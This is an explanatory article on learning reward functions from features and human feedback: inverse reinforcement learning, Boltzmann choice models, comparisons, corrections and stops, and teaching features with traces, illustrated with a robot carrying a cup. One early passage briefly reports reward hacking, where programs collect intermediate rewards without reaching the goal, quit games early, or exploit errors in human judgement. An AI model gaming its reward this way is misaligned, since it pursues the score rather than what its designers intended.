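# Learning rewards from features, and what to ask people when learning them

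## Rewards, features and human feedback

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers the objective it should pursue from what people do or say. It grew out of reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for them and adjusts its behaviour to collect a higher total. Traditionally, a designer writes the rule that produces the score, called the reward function, in advance. In reward learning, a person instead supplies evidence about it, perhaps by performing the task or by saying which of two attempts was better. The learned reward can be one opaque function from raw input to score, or it can combine separate features, such as a cup's distance from a laptop or the factual accuracy of an answer, each with a weight for how much it counts. The form affects how much human input the learner needs, and perhaps whether anyone can check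 what it has learned.

### Why learn a reward from people

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used highway driving as an example of a reward that is hard to write down. A driver keeps a safe following distance, stays away from the kerb and pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, may slightly prefer the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither was confident he could assign a weight to each of these concerns. Engineers they had spoken to usually adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Showing a learner how to drive is much easier than specifying the reward this way.

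A mistake in a hand-written reward can also do real damage, because the system maximises what the designer wrote, even if the designer meant something else. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists cases in which a program collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, or left a game early to avoid losing points. The survey does not present human feedback as a cure, since a program can also learn to exploit errors in human judgement, and researchers still dispute how far the method solves the problem.

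Kaufmann and colleagues explain that having a person score every action rarely works, because it takes constant attention, training has to wait for each score, and people find it hard to give consistent numbers. Instead, the learner usually fits a reward function to a modest amount of feedback and then uses that function to score actions.

### A robot carrying a cup

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the angles of a robot's joints and the positions of the objects around it. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at a task. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step, sometimes with later steps counting for less.

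A feature is a measurable aspect of a state, behaviour or answer that a person may care about. A linear reward adds the features up, each multiplied by its feature weight:

reward of a trajectory = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_k × feature k

The size of a weight says how much the feature counts, and its sign says in which direction.

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, use a household scene that suits these definitions well. A robot arm carries a cup across a table, and its owner wants the cup kept away from a laptop. Suppose that only two features matter, closeness to the laptop and height above the table, and that the owner dislikes both. It is then simpler to speak of a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed:

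cost of a route = w_L × closeness to the laptop + w_H × height above the table

Three routes are possible. Route A stays low as it passes the laptop, route B lifts the cup and goes wide around the laptop, and route C is a compromise between the two.

| Route | Closeness | Height | Cost with weights (2, 1) | Cost with weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
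| C | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

An owner who worries mostly about the laptop, with weights (2, 1), likes B best. An owner who worries mostly about height, with weights (1, 2), likes A and C equally and B least. The robot can measure closeness and height itself, but it lacks the weights.

Real problems have more features, though often not many more. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled how 25 taxi drivers chose their routes around Pittsburgh, using over 100,000 miles of GPS records. The model described every path by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. It learned a weight for each count rather than for each of the more than 300,000 segments in the road network. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared about 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared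 with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route. The weights could also be converted into seconds, to estimate roughly how much driving time a left turn was equivalent to for a driver.

### What each form gives up

The main attraction of a linear reward is that it needs little data. Abbeel and Ng proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, their method comes within ε of the expert's performance if it sees m demonstrations, where

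m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

Here k is the number of features and γ is the discount on later rewards. The number of states does not appear, so a bigger house would not by itself require more demonstrations, but a longer list of features would.

All of this assumes that the designer has listed the right features. Abbeel and Ng also considered a true reward that is a weighted sum plus some leftover term, in which case the extra loss is at most proportional to the largest value of that leftover. This is reassuring only when the leftover is small. Suppose the cup's owner also cares about the cup staying upright. Neither closeness nor height records tilt, so no choice of w_L and w_H penalises a spill, however much feedback the owner gives. More feedback may even make things worse, since the learner can only attribute the owner's reaction to a tilted cup to a preference about laptops or heights.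 Bobu and colleagues warn of this kind of misreading, and *Masked IRL* (2025) likewise warns that poorly chosen features can produce unsafe behaviour in current robots. Replacing the weighted sum with a neural network over the same features does not help, because the network still receives no information about tilt.

A monolithic reward avoids the problem by learning a single function from the raw state, image or text to a score, so nobody has to decide beforehand what matters. But a flexible function can explain the same feedback in many ways. Bobu and colleagues point out that if the owner guides the cup around the laptop once, the laptop may have been the reason, but the owner may instead have wanted the cup upright, or may simply like curved paths. Ruling out the wrong explanations takes many varied demonstrations, and the learned reward may be badly wrong in situations very different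 from those demonstrated.

Some of this ambiguity remains even with unlimited demonstrations or comparisons. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions stay indistinguishable. This ambiguity is often harmless in the environment where the data came from, because the same behaviour is optimal there under all the remaining candidates. But if the reward may depend on which state an action leads to, then for many kinds of data the learned reward is essentially unconstrained wherever a new environment responds differently to an action. A reward learned in a simulator can therefore fail on a physical robot whose movements differ slightly from the simulated ones.

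Features reduce the ambiguity without removing it. Ziebart and colleagues note that setting every weight to zero makes any behaviour optimal, so demonstrations alone never determine a single set of weights. In the cup example, doubling both weights leaves the order of the routes unchanged. Still, two numbers are a far smaller space to search than all functions of the robot's state. If a designer can list what matters, the linear form seems the better choice. Bobu and colleagues argue that no designer can do this for most household tasks, so they propose having people teach the features first and the weights afterwards.

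### Five kinds of human input

People can convey a reward in many ways. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) describes most kinds of input as a choice from a set of options, each corresponding to some behaviour of the robot. Often the person never sees the options listed.

In a demonstration, a person performs the task, and the options are all the trajectories the person could have produced. In a comparison, the person sees two behaviours or two answers and picks the better one.

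A correction changes what the system is doing, as when the owner pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop. The options are the different pushes the owner could have given. Jeon and colleagues assume that a push smoothly bends the rest of the planned route, so the learner can score the bent route like any other. A stop is a cruder form of feedback, in which the person switches the robot off partway through. The person could instead have let the robot continue, so the learner infers that standing still from that moment on was better than finishing the route.

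A feature-level answer is about a feature itself. The owner might say that height does not matter, that lower is better, or that the laptop was the reason for choosing route B. Kaufmann and colleagues classify statements about what matters as a supplement to other feedback, because they mean little without a task to apply them to. A person can also teach the robot a feature it does not yet have, for example with a feature trace, a sequence of states along which that feature steadily decreases. These kinds of input differ a good deal in how much they reveal and how much effort they take.

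### A model of noisy choice

People make mistakes and change their minds, so a learner cannot treat every choice as proof. It needs a formula for how likely a person with a given reward is to pick each option. The standard one is the Boltzmann model:

P(choosing option i) = exp(β × reward of i) / sum over all options j of exp(β × reward of j)

The rationality parameter β sets how closely a person's choices follow the reward. At zero the person picks at random, and as β grows they pick the best option almost every time. Jeon and colleagues justify the Boltzmann model by showing that it adds the fewest assumptions to what we know. If we know only that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some fixed amount on average, the Boltzmann model is the distribution that assumes nothing further (the maximum-entropy distribution).

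For the owner with weights (2, 1) and β = 1, the model gives route A a probability of 0.19, route B 0.47 and route C 0.34. With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952 to turn pairwise results into scores:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (cost of A − cost of B)))

With weights (2, 1), B's cost is 0.9 lower than A's, and the probability of choosing B is 0.71. With weights (1, 2), B's cost is 0.3 higher than A's, and the probability drops to 0.43. The Elo system in chess similarly predicts who will win from the gap between two players' ratings.

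The robot learns the weights by working backwards from the owner's choices. Suppose it initially considers the two sets of weights equally likely, and the owner then picks B over A. That choice is more probable under weights of (2, 1), so the odds shift to about five to three in favour of those weights. One answer is weak evidence, but many answers about different routes can together provide much stronger evidence.

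Doubling β in the formula has the same effect as doubling both weights, so we can't tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or chooses carefully. The formula also implies that people almost never make mistakes once the gap between two options is large enough. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, thought this unrealistic because people make mistakes even on easy questions, so they assumed that 10% of answers were random. In the cup example, this would lower the prediction only slightly, from 0.71 to 0.69. It would also cap all predictions at 0.95, which would limit how far one careless answer could shift the learned reward.

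### From hand-made features to trained reward models

Early work called the problem inverse reinforcement learning, because it starts from good behaviour and works back to the reward. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) identified the ambiguity as the central difficulty, and suggested choosing the reward that best separates the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Four years later, Abbeel and Ng showed that a learner need not resolve the ambiguity if the reward is linear. Two ways of behaving with the same expected feature totals then earn the same reward, whatever the weights are, so a learner that matches the expert's totals does as well as the expert, even if it never finds the expert's weights. Ziebart and colleagues added probabilities by applying the Boltzmann form to whole paths.

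People supplied the features in all of these applications. In *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015) kept Ziebart's training objective but replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network. The older linear method is the special case of a network with a single linear output. With layers that also took input from neighbouring grid cells, the network could work from raw input without precomputed spatial features. The tests were small and used simplified grid worlds with artificial demonstrations, but they showed that the training method did not depend on a linear reward.

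Comparisons had a separate origin. Kaufmann and colleagues trace their use in reinforcement learning to two independent papers from 2011, and some of the work that followed still assumed hand-coded features. Christiano and colleagues dropped that assumption. Their contractors compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, typically answering in three to five seconds, and spent between half an hour and five hours on each task. A neural network learned the reward from these answers while the program trained to maximise it. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious formula. The approach later spread to language models, where a trained network called a reward model scores answers in place of a person. However, *Masked IRL* notes that each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and that learning a single reward often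 takes thousands of comparisons.

Both lines of work continue. *Robometer* (2026) uses comparisons of trajectories to train general-purpose reward models for robots. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still writes the reward as weights times features, and applies the Boltzmann model to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) also keeps the linear form, but notes its longstanding weakness that someone must specify the relevant features before the robot starts work. It addresses this by using spoken or written corrections to identify which features matter and demonstrations to set the weights. Researchers also combine kinds of feedback more freely than they used to. For a simulated lunar lander, *MAVRL* (2026) sets a budget of 256 comparisons,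 256 ratings and 256 stops, but only 32 demonstrations.

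## What demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and stops reveal

Jeon and colleagues proposed reward-rational choice, a formalism that gives different kinds of evidence about a reward, such as a push on a robot's arm and a choice between two video clips, the same mathematical form. This lets us work out how far each kind narrows down the feature weights. Which kind narrows them most depends heavily on how many answers the learner can collect.

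### From a choice to a constraint

Besides the set of options a person chose from, the formalism needs a rule for turning each option into robot behaviour, which Jeon and colleagues call the grounding function. A learner needs this rule because it can score a trajectory but cannot directly score a push, a button press or a sentence. In a comparison, the options are already trajectories, so the rule leaves them unchanged. If someone tells the robot to avoid the rug, the rule maps that instruction to all the routes that stay off the rug.

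If β is very large in the Boltzmann model, a choice becomes a constraint on the reward:

reward of the chosen option ≥ reward of every other option

With a linear reward, each of these inequalities rules out some weights. The weights that satisfy every inequality form the feasible set.

Suppose the cup's owner prefers route B (closeness 0.1, height 0.6) to route A (0.8 and 0.1). B must then cost no more than A:

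0.1 w_L + 0.6 w_H ≤ 0.8 w_L + 0.1 w_H

This simplifies to w_L / w_H ≥ 5/7. If the owner instead demonstrates B when A and C were also available, the learner gets this inequality and a second from B against C (closeness 0.4, height 0.3), which requires w_L / w_H ≥ 1. The demonstration is more informative, but neither answer determines the ratio. Owners with weights (2, 1) and (100, 1) would both have chosen B.

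Suppose the robot sets off along A and the owner pushes the arm so that the route becomes C. If the learner treats the push as a preference for C over A, the ratio must be at least 1/2. Suppose instead that the owner switches the robot off on route A, just before it reaches the laptop. The closeness would have been 0.8 if the robot had continued, and is 0.3 if it stands still. The arm is at the same height either way, so height cancels out and the learner can infer only that closeness is undesirable.

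| Feedback | Constraint | Possible ratios remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on route A | w_L ≥ 0 | 100% |
| Correction from A to C | w_L / w_H ≥ 1/2 | 70% |
| Comparison, B over A | w_L / w_H ≥ 5/7 | 61% |
| Demonstration of B | w_L / w_H ≥ 1 | 50% |

If both weights are positive, each ratio corresponds to a direction within a 90-degree range on a graph of w_L against w_H. The last column gives the share of that range that remains. The ranking depends partly on which routes the robot happened to offer, since comparing B with C would have been as informative as the demonstration.

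Jeon and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a small grid in which a robot can walk on a rug, get it dirty and reach a goal. Comparing two routes that both end at the goal rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but reveals nothing about the goal. A correction doesn't show that the goal is good either, because every corrected route still ends there. A demonstration does, because some of the routes the person could have taken never reach the goal.

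A learner can combine different kinds of feedback by keeping only the weights that satisfy every constraint. In another example, a robot arm has to trade off efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, and there are 1,371 candidate sets of weights. A designer's first attempt at a reward, one improved trajectory and one comparison were enough to leave only weights that produced the right behaviour in all four layouts. However, the feedback was chosen to fit known true weights, so the example shows what is possible with ideal feedback.

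### The options a person had in mind

In a comparison, the options are known because the robot displayed them. For a demonstration, correction or stop, the learner has to assume a set of options, and that assumption can matter a great deal.

The table treats the correction as a choice between only A and C. If the owner could also have pushed the arm onto route B, then choosing C implies that C is at least as good as B, so w_L is at most w_H. The ratio then lies between 1/2 and 1, which is 20% of the original range. This is more informative than anything in the table, provided the owner could have chosen B. But the owner might have weights (2, 1) and like B best, yet be unable to push the arm that far. The learner would then have ruled out the true weights, and if it treats choices as hard constraints, no later feedback can bring them back.

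Errors of this sort can be catastrophic in some cases, according to work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) that Skalse and Abate (2024) discuss in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A learner also can't apply the formula directly to demonstrations, because the options for a demonstration are a very large and possibly infinite set of trajectories, according to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025). That paper proposes treating feedback as a set of orderings instead, in which some trajectories rank above others.

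Researchers also disagree about how to model a stop. Jeon and colleagues treat it as a choice between standing still and carrying on, while *MAVRL* assumes that a person becomes more likely to press the button as the robot's mistakes add up:

chance of a stop at this step = 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall)

The shortfall measures how much worse the robot's actions so far have been than the best ones available, and older mistakes can count for less. A larger λ describes a less forgiving supervisor. With λ = 1, a shortfall of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a stop at that step, and a shortfall of 2 gives 86%. The same button press is evidence about the robot's plans in one model and about its past actions in the other. In both models, the press does not reveal what the robot should have done.

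People may also have options that a model leaves out. Earlier methods for learning from physical corrections all assumed that the person moves the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) adds the possibility that the person moves something in the scene. For example, the cup's owner might slide the laptop out of the way instead of moving the arm.

Finally, when a person can give several kinds of feedback, the kind they choose is also informative. Jeon and colleagues simulated a robot near a patch of lava, with a person who could either correct its route or switch it off. A learner that used this choice as evidence ruled out more reward functions than one that used only the feedback itself. The advantage disappeared when the simulated person chose the kind of feedback at random. Real people may well choose whichever kind is quickest to give, so it is unclear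 how much a robot would gain from interpreting their choice.

### Demonstrations win early and comparisons win in the limit

In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues measured how quickly each kind of feedback shrinks the feasible set. In a small gridworld with two features, they drew random queries of each kind and calculated what fraction of the possible weights still fitted the answers.

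With five queries of each kind, demonstrations left the smallest feasible set, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. A demonstration supplies many inequalities at once, because it shows that the expert's action at each visited state is at least as good as the alternatives there, while a query of any other kind supplies only one. Larian and colleagues also varied the number of queries from 1 to 20, with 100 random draws for each setting. A single demonstration left only a narrow range of weights. A single comparison left a much wider range, but comparisons came close to demonstrations at about 15 queries. The gains from corrections and stops levelled off because later answers mostly repeated information from earlier ones.

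Comparing methods by number of queries probably makes demonstrations look better than they should, since performing a task usually takes a person much longer than picking the better of two clips. If both methods were given equal human time, comparisons might catch up sooner.

The order changes if answers are unlimited and free of errors. Comparisons then leave the smallest feasible set, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Larian and colleagues describe comparisons as overtaking demonstrations as the budget grows, but in their tests demonstrations left the smallest average feasible set at every budget. The evidence for the reversal is therefore mathematical, although Jeon and colleagues found in gridworld tests that demonstrations were most useful early on and comparisons later.

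Three propositions explain why unlimited comparisons reveal more than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or stops. Half of each argument is the same. A demonstration, correction or stop always amounts to preferring one trajectory to another, and a comparison can involve any two trajectories, so unlimited comparisons can supply every constraint that the other kinds of feedback can. The other half has to show that comparisons also supply additional constraints.

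Proposition 1 deals with demonstrations, which never show how the owner would rank two routes that are both worse than the best one. Suppose we add a fourth route, D, with closeness 0.3 and height 0.9. B is better than D on both features, so demonstrating B still shows only that the ratio is at least 1. But an owner with weights (2, 1) prefers D to A, because D has the lower weighted sum of features (1.5 against 1.7), and that preference implies a ratio of at least 1.6. The same owner prefers C to D, which implies a ratio of at most 6. Comparisons can therefore place the ratio between 1.6 and 6, while further demonstrations among these four routes would add nothing.

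Comparisons can reveal more than corrections (Proposition 2) because they can rank routes that start in different places, such as one from the kitchen counter and one from the desk. A corrected route starts from the same place as the original. If the robot always starts from the same place, comparisons lose this advantage, because every comparison could also have been a correction.

Proposition 3 covers stops. The difference between a halted route and the full route depends only on the features of states along that route. Stopping a robot that was never going to pass the laptop therefore can't reveal anything about laptops, whereas in a comparison a person can be asked to choose between that route and one that does pass the laptop. This limitation is more serious when there are many features, since in a world with only two, a single route may involve both.

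All three propositions also assume, as Larian and colleagues state in their appendix, that at least one comparison has an answer that the other feedback doesn't already imply. The original cup example, with only three routes, doesn't meet this assumption for demonstrations. The learner can infer from a full ranking of A, B and C that w_L is at least w_H, but it could already have inferred this from the demonstration of B.

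The analysis also assumes that the learner knows every relevant feature, that the reward is linear and that the teacher makes no mistakes. If tilt is missing from the features, a small feasible set may just mean the learner has become confident about the wrong weights.

Even in simulation, the ranking can change with the choice of queries. In a second gridworld, the true reward had a weight of −8 on entering lava, compared with −2 on being next to it and −1 on distance from the goal. When Larian and colleagues sampled queries at random, the robot learned a better reward from stops than from comparisons. The stops came mostly just before the robot entered lava, the most important thing to learn about, whereas the two random routes in a comparison seldom differed in whether they touched it. A kind of feedback that is weak in general can be very useful if people give it at the right moments.

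### Ambiguity that more feedback cannot remove

More answers do not always help. Suppose a shelf sits just above the table, so that every route the robot can take has the same height. The owner's choices can then show that closeness is bad, but not how much height matters, because weights of (2, 10) explain every answer as well as the true weights of (2, 1). In an open room, a robot with weights of (2, 10) would pick route A, the one the owner likes least, because those weights give A a cost of 2.6, compared with 3.8 for C and 6.2 for B.

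Theorem 1 in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* generalises this example. Each pair of routes in an environment has a feature difference. If a second environment allows a difference that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some wrong weights fit all possible feedback from the first environment but conflict with feedback from the second.

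The proof constructs such weights by taking the part of the new difference that is perpendicular to all the old ones and adding a multiple of it to the true weights. This changes no answer in the first environment, because the added part contributes zero to every difference there. A large enough multiple reverses a preference in the second environment. In the shelf example, the new direction is height, and adding 9 to its weight makes the robot choose the wrong route.

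Larian and colleagues also calculated feasible sets for 200 random layouts of a tiny grid, using all the optimal demonstrations in each one. Some layouts left a narrow range of weights, while others left a much wider one. Since no demonstrations were missing, the variation came from the layouts.

Skalse and colleagues give similar advice but argue for it differently. They prove that combining two kinds of data reduces ambiguity whenever each resolves something the other leaves open. But within a single environment, most kinds of data seem to leave similar things open, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data from several environments. For the cup's owner, a few answers in a differently arranged room could be more useful than many more answers in the first room.

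### When mistakes are informative

Skalse and colleagues show that, for comparisons, a person who makes the right kind of mistakes can reveal more than a person who makes none. So a perfect teacher, which Larian and colleagues assume, is not always the best case for a learner, though it may seem to be.

Suppose the owner has weights (2, 1) and β = 1, and answers the same two questions many times. According to the Boltzmann model, the owner picks B over A 71% of the time and C over A 65% of the time. A learner that knows β can convert these frequencies back into cost gaps of 0.9 and 0.6:

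0.7 w_L − 0.5 w_H = 0.9

0.4 w_L − 0.2 w_H = 0.6

The only solution is w_L = 2 and w_H = 1. An owner who never made mistakes would pick B and C every time, and the learner would know only that w_L/w_H is at least 5/7. The frequency of Boltzmann mistakes reveals how far apart the options are, as well as the order that error-free answers would reveal.

In general, a learner that can ask for unlimited comparisons between trajectory fragments of any length can recover the reward of every transition that is possible in the environment, even without a list of features. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise in people's answers. The learner must also ask about each pair many times, and people who see the same question again may repeat their earlier answer. It would therefore be unwise to count on this result with real people.

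Demonstrations leave more open, even in the limit. One kind of change that they can't detect is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering certain states and takes it back on leaving them:

new reward = old reward + γ × potential of the next state − potential of the current state

For example, the owner might get a small bonus whenever the cup goes up and lose it when the cup comes down. These cancel out, so the owner would carry the cup the same way without them. Error-free demonstrations are even more ambiguous, because they show which actions are best but not by how much, and give little information about the reward in places the expert never visits.

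Most such ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, but error-free comparisons are an exception when the outcomes of actions are uncertain. A learner that knows B is better than C, and C better than A, still can't tell whether to take C for certain or accept an even chance of A or B. Features can supply the missing information. The average closeness of A and B is 0.45 and their average height is 0.35, both higher than C's, so an owner who dislikes both features should prefer C. A monolithic reward learned from the same three comparisons could favor either option.

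Human mistakes rarely follow such a simple formula. Skalse and Abate note that people seem to discount the future differently than most models assume, and that they are often sensitive to risk, though standard methods assume they aren't. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) in which a wrong model of the person led to large errors in the learned reward, although the errors shrank as the model improved. Learning the model of the person from the same data doesn't easily solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that a learner biased toward simple explanations will always face degenerate solutions, which misidentify both the person's reward and how the person chooses.

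A person's answers may also depend on circumstances that these formulas omit. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers and classified feedback along nine dimensions, with seven further measures of its quality. They extend reward-rational choice with a description of the situation, including the person's knowledge and fatigue and what the interface allows. A learner that doesn't account for fatigue might interpret careless answers late in a session as weak preferences.

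### Six kinds of feedback in simulation

The theory predicts how feasible sets shrink, but a designer ultimately cares about how a system behaves after training on the learned reward. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) tested this in ten simulated environments, including six with walking, running or swimming robots and three with driving tasks. They compared six types of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such descriptions.

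A program, rather than people, generated all the feedback from the true reward or from expert systems that had already learned the task. There were five datasets for each kind of feedback, each containing 10,000 items. Most items concerned segments of up to 50 steps. A six-layer neural network then learned a reward from each dataset, without a list of named features, and a new agent trained on that reward.

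No kind of feedback did best in every environment, but the two descriptive kinds generally did better than the rest, except in the swimming task, where demonstrations beat them. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents that matched the expert. In others, such as the swimming task and a four-legged walking task, agents did significantly worse than they would have with the true reward. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, which casts doubt on the common use of comparisons as the default.

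Descriptions succeeded largely because of how Metz and colleagues produced them. They grouped similar state-action pairs into 10,000 clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. The network therefore received 10,000 numbers taken almost directly from the reward it had to learn. It also didn't have to infer which moment in a 50-step segment had made it good or bad. A person could hardly supply labels like these, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptive feedback is difficult to collect in practice. The result suggests that information about particular kinds of states is valuable, but it doesn't show that people can provide it accurately.

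The results also don't settle whether demonstrations or comparisons reveal more. Metz and colleagues turned each demonstration into a preference for the expert's behaviour over a random trajectory. This gives only one constraint per demonstration, and a fairly weak one, since the expert only has to beat random behaviour. Larian and colleagues extract many constraints from each demonstration. The experiment therefore removes the main advantage that demonstrations have in the theory.

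To study mistakes, Metz and colleagues added random noise to the rewards behind the ratings, comparisons and descriptions, and to the states and actions in the demonstrations. The noise reversed comparisons mostly when the two segments had nearly equal rewards. Rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward than those learned from descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final behaviour, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the network from giving too much weight to tiny differences. But they warn that their method may understate human error, since people misclick and misunderstand questions even when the right answer is obvious.

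A learned reward could also be useful without closely matching the true one. Rewards learned from demonstrations and corrections correlated less with the true reward than those learned from other kinds of feedback. Yet in a task with a simulated humanoid, agents trained on poorly correlated rewards came close to expert performance, while in the four-legged task, behaviour was disappointing despite a high correlation. Good behaviour is therefore not proof that a learned reward correctly captures what people value.

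Combining all six kinds had mixed results. Metz and colleagues trained a separate reward for each kind and averaged their predictions. This matched the best single kind in a running task, but in one of the walking tasks it did no better than the average single kind. Preliminary tests suggested that leaving out the weakest kind helped. *MAVRL* instead infers one shared reward, using a separate model of how people produce each kind of feedback. Across its benchmarks, the shared reward outperformed rewards learned from a single kind, and the resulting behaviour was more robust to changes in the environment. Combining the evidence before learning a reward may therefore work better than averaging separately learned rewards, though these tests also used simulated feedback.

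## Teaching a robot one feature at a time

Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections can all help a robot set its weights, but they are a poor way to teach it a feature it lacks, such as the tilt of the cup. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) proposed that the robot should ask for a different kind of input that teaches only the missing feature. Their original method, FERL, adds features to a robot that already has some. Bobu and colleagues extended it in 2022 so that a person can build a whole reward this way, starting with no features.

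### Why traces instead of numbers

Bobu and colleagues give two reasons not to teach a feature by showing the owner many states and asking for the feature's value in each. The robot would need a very large set of answers to learn anything useful, and the numbers would be unreliable, as they are when people score actions directly. People find it much easier to judge which of two cups is closer to a laptop, one right above it or one at the edge of the table, than to give a number for either.

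A feature trace collects many of these judgements in a single movement. The owner places the robot's hand above the middle of the laptop, where closeness is highest, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way, and closeness should fall from each state to the next. To teach tilt, the owner starts with the cup upside down and gradually turns it upright. People can guide a small arm by hand, and a larger one by remote control or in a simulator. Traces work best if they start at different heights and go in different directions, because repeating the same trace doesn't help.

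A trace looks a little like a demonstration, but it usually starts in a state the robot should avoid, and it doesn't have to accomplish any part of the task. It also doesn't show how much the feature matters, because that weight is determined later.

### Turning traces into a feature

A small neural network learns to convert the robot's state s into a feature value, written φ(s). For any two states in a trace, the earlier one should have the higher value. The network's current values imply a probability for that ordering:

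P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model with feature values in place of rewards. It allows for small slips, such as a hand that drifts back towards the laptop for a moment. Training makes the recorded orderings as probable as possible by minimising the ordering loss:

ordering loss = − sum over ordered pairs of log P(s above s′)

Suppose the network gives 0.6 to a state above the laptop and 0.4 to a later state farther away. The probability of the correct order is 0.55, and the pair adds 0.60 to the loss. Swapping the two values would raise that amount to 0.80, while moving them apart to 0.9 and 0.1 would lower it to 0.37.

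The ordering loss only compares states within the same trace. One trace could therefore run from 1.0 down to 0.6 and another from 0.5 down to 0, even though both began above the middle of the laptop. To prevent this, Bobu and colleagues assume that every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. They pair each start with every other start, and each end with every other end, and train the network to be unable to tell which state in a pair ranks higher:

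equivalence loss = − sum over equivalence pairs of [log P(s above s′) + log P(s′ above s)]

A pair adds the least to the equivalence loss, about 1.39, when its two states have equal values. Two starting states with values of 0.9 and 0.5 would add 1.43. Bobu and colleagues also tried penalising the distance between the two values directly, but this gave worse features. The full loss is the ordering loss plus λ times the equivalence loss, where λ sets the balance between them.

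A few traces produce a lot of training data. A trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten traces contain 4,650. The ten starts form 45 equivalence pairs and the ten ends form another 45, for a total of 90. With more than 50 ordered pairs for every equivalence pair, training could produce features whose starting values differ widely between traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore included each equivalence pair five times and set λ to 10, so that the 90 pairs count roughly as much as 4,500 pairs would.

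The 4,650 orderings are not independent. If each state ranks above the next one, the 30 neighbouring pairs in a trace already imply the other 435. Ten movements still give 300 separate orderings, while comparing two video clips gives one.

Orderings also don't determine how the feature's values are spaced. The owner shows that closeness falls along the trace, but not whether it falls evenly or mostly in the first few centimetres. The ordering loss tends to spread the values over the recorded states, so if the owner moves slowly near the laptop, the robot may learn a feature that changes most there. The spacing could matter later, because a linear reward adds feature values together and trades one against another. The distance features in the experiments fall at a constant rate up to a cutoff, so an owner who moves at a steady speed should reproduce them fairly well.

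For some features, a trace from the highest value to the lowest is awkward or impossible. The owner can then state where a trace starts and ends, as a percentage of the feature's range. The learner uses these relative values, v₀ for the start and v_n for the end, to adjust the network's output before applying the equivalence loss:

adjusted start = φ(start) + (1 − v₀) × range

adjusted end = φ(end) − v_n × range

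By default, v₀ is 100% and v_n is 0%, and the learner makes no adjustment. If the owner sets v₀ to 50%, the learner adds half the range to the value at this start before comparing it with the other starts. The loss is then smallest when the unadjusted value is halfway down the range. Relative values require some of the numerical answers that traces were meant to avoid, but the owner gives at most two per trace, and most features don't need them.

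When training ends, the robot rescales the feature to a standard range. Without this step, a feature with large raw values could dominate the reward even if its weight were small.

### From features to weights

In the offline version of FERL, the robot starts with an empty list of features. The owner teaches closeness with one batch of traces, height with another, and so on until the list seems complete, and then demonstrates the task a few times. The robot treats the demonstrations as Boltzmann choices with β = 1 and looks for the weights that make them most probable, as in the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues. For a linear reward, the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is a difference between feature totals:

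gradient = average feature totals of the demonstrations − average feature totals of the robot's routes

A feature total is the sum of a feature's values over every state in a route. Computing the exact gradient would require averaging feature totals over all possible routes, which is impractical for a robot arm. Instead, the robot plans the best route under its current weights between the start and goal of each demonstration. If the average feature totals of the planned routes match those of the demonstrations, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

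For a cost, the sign reverses:

new weight = old weight − step size × (demonstrated total − robot's total)

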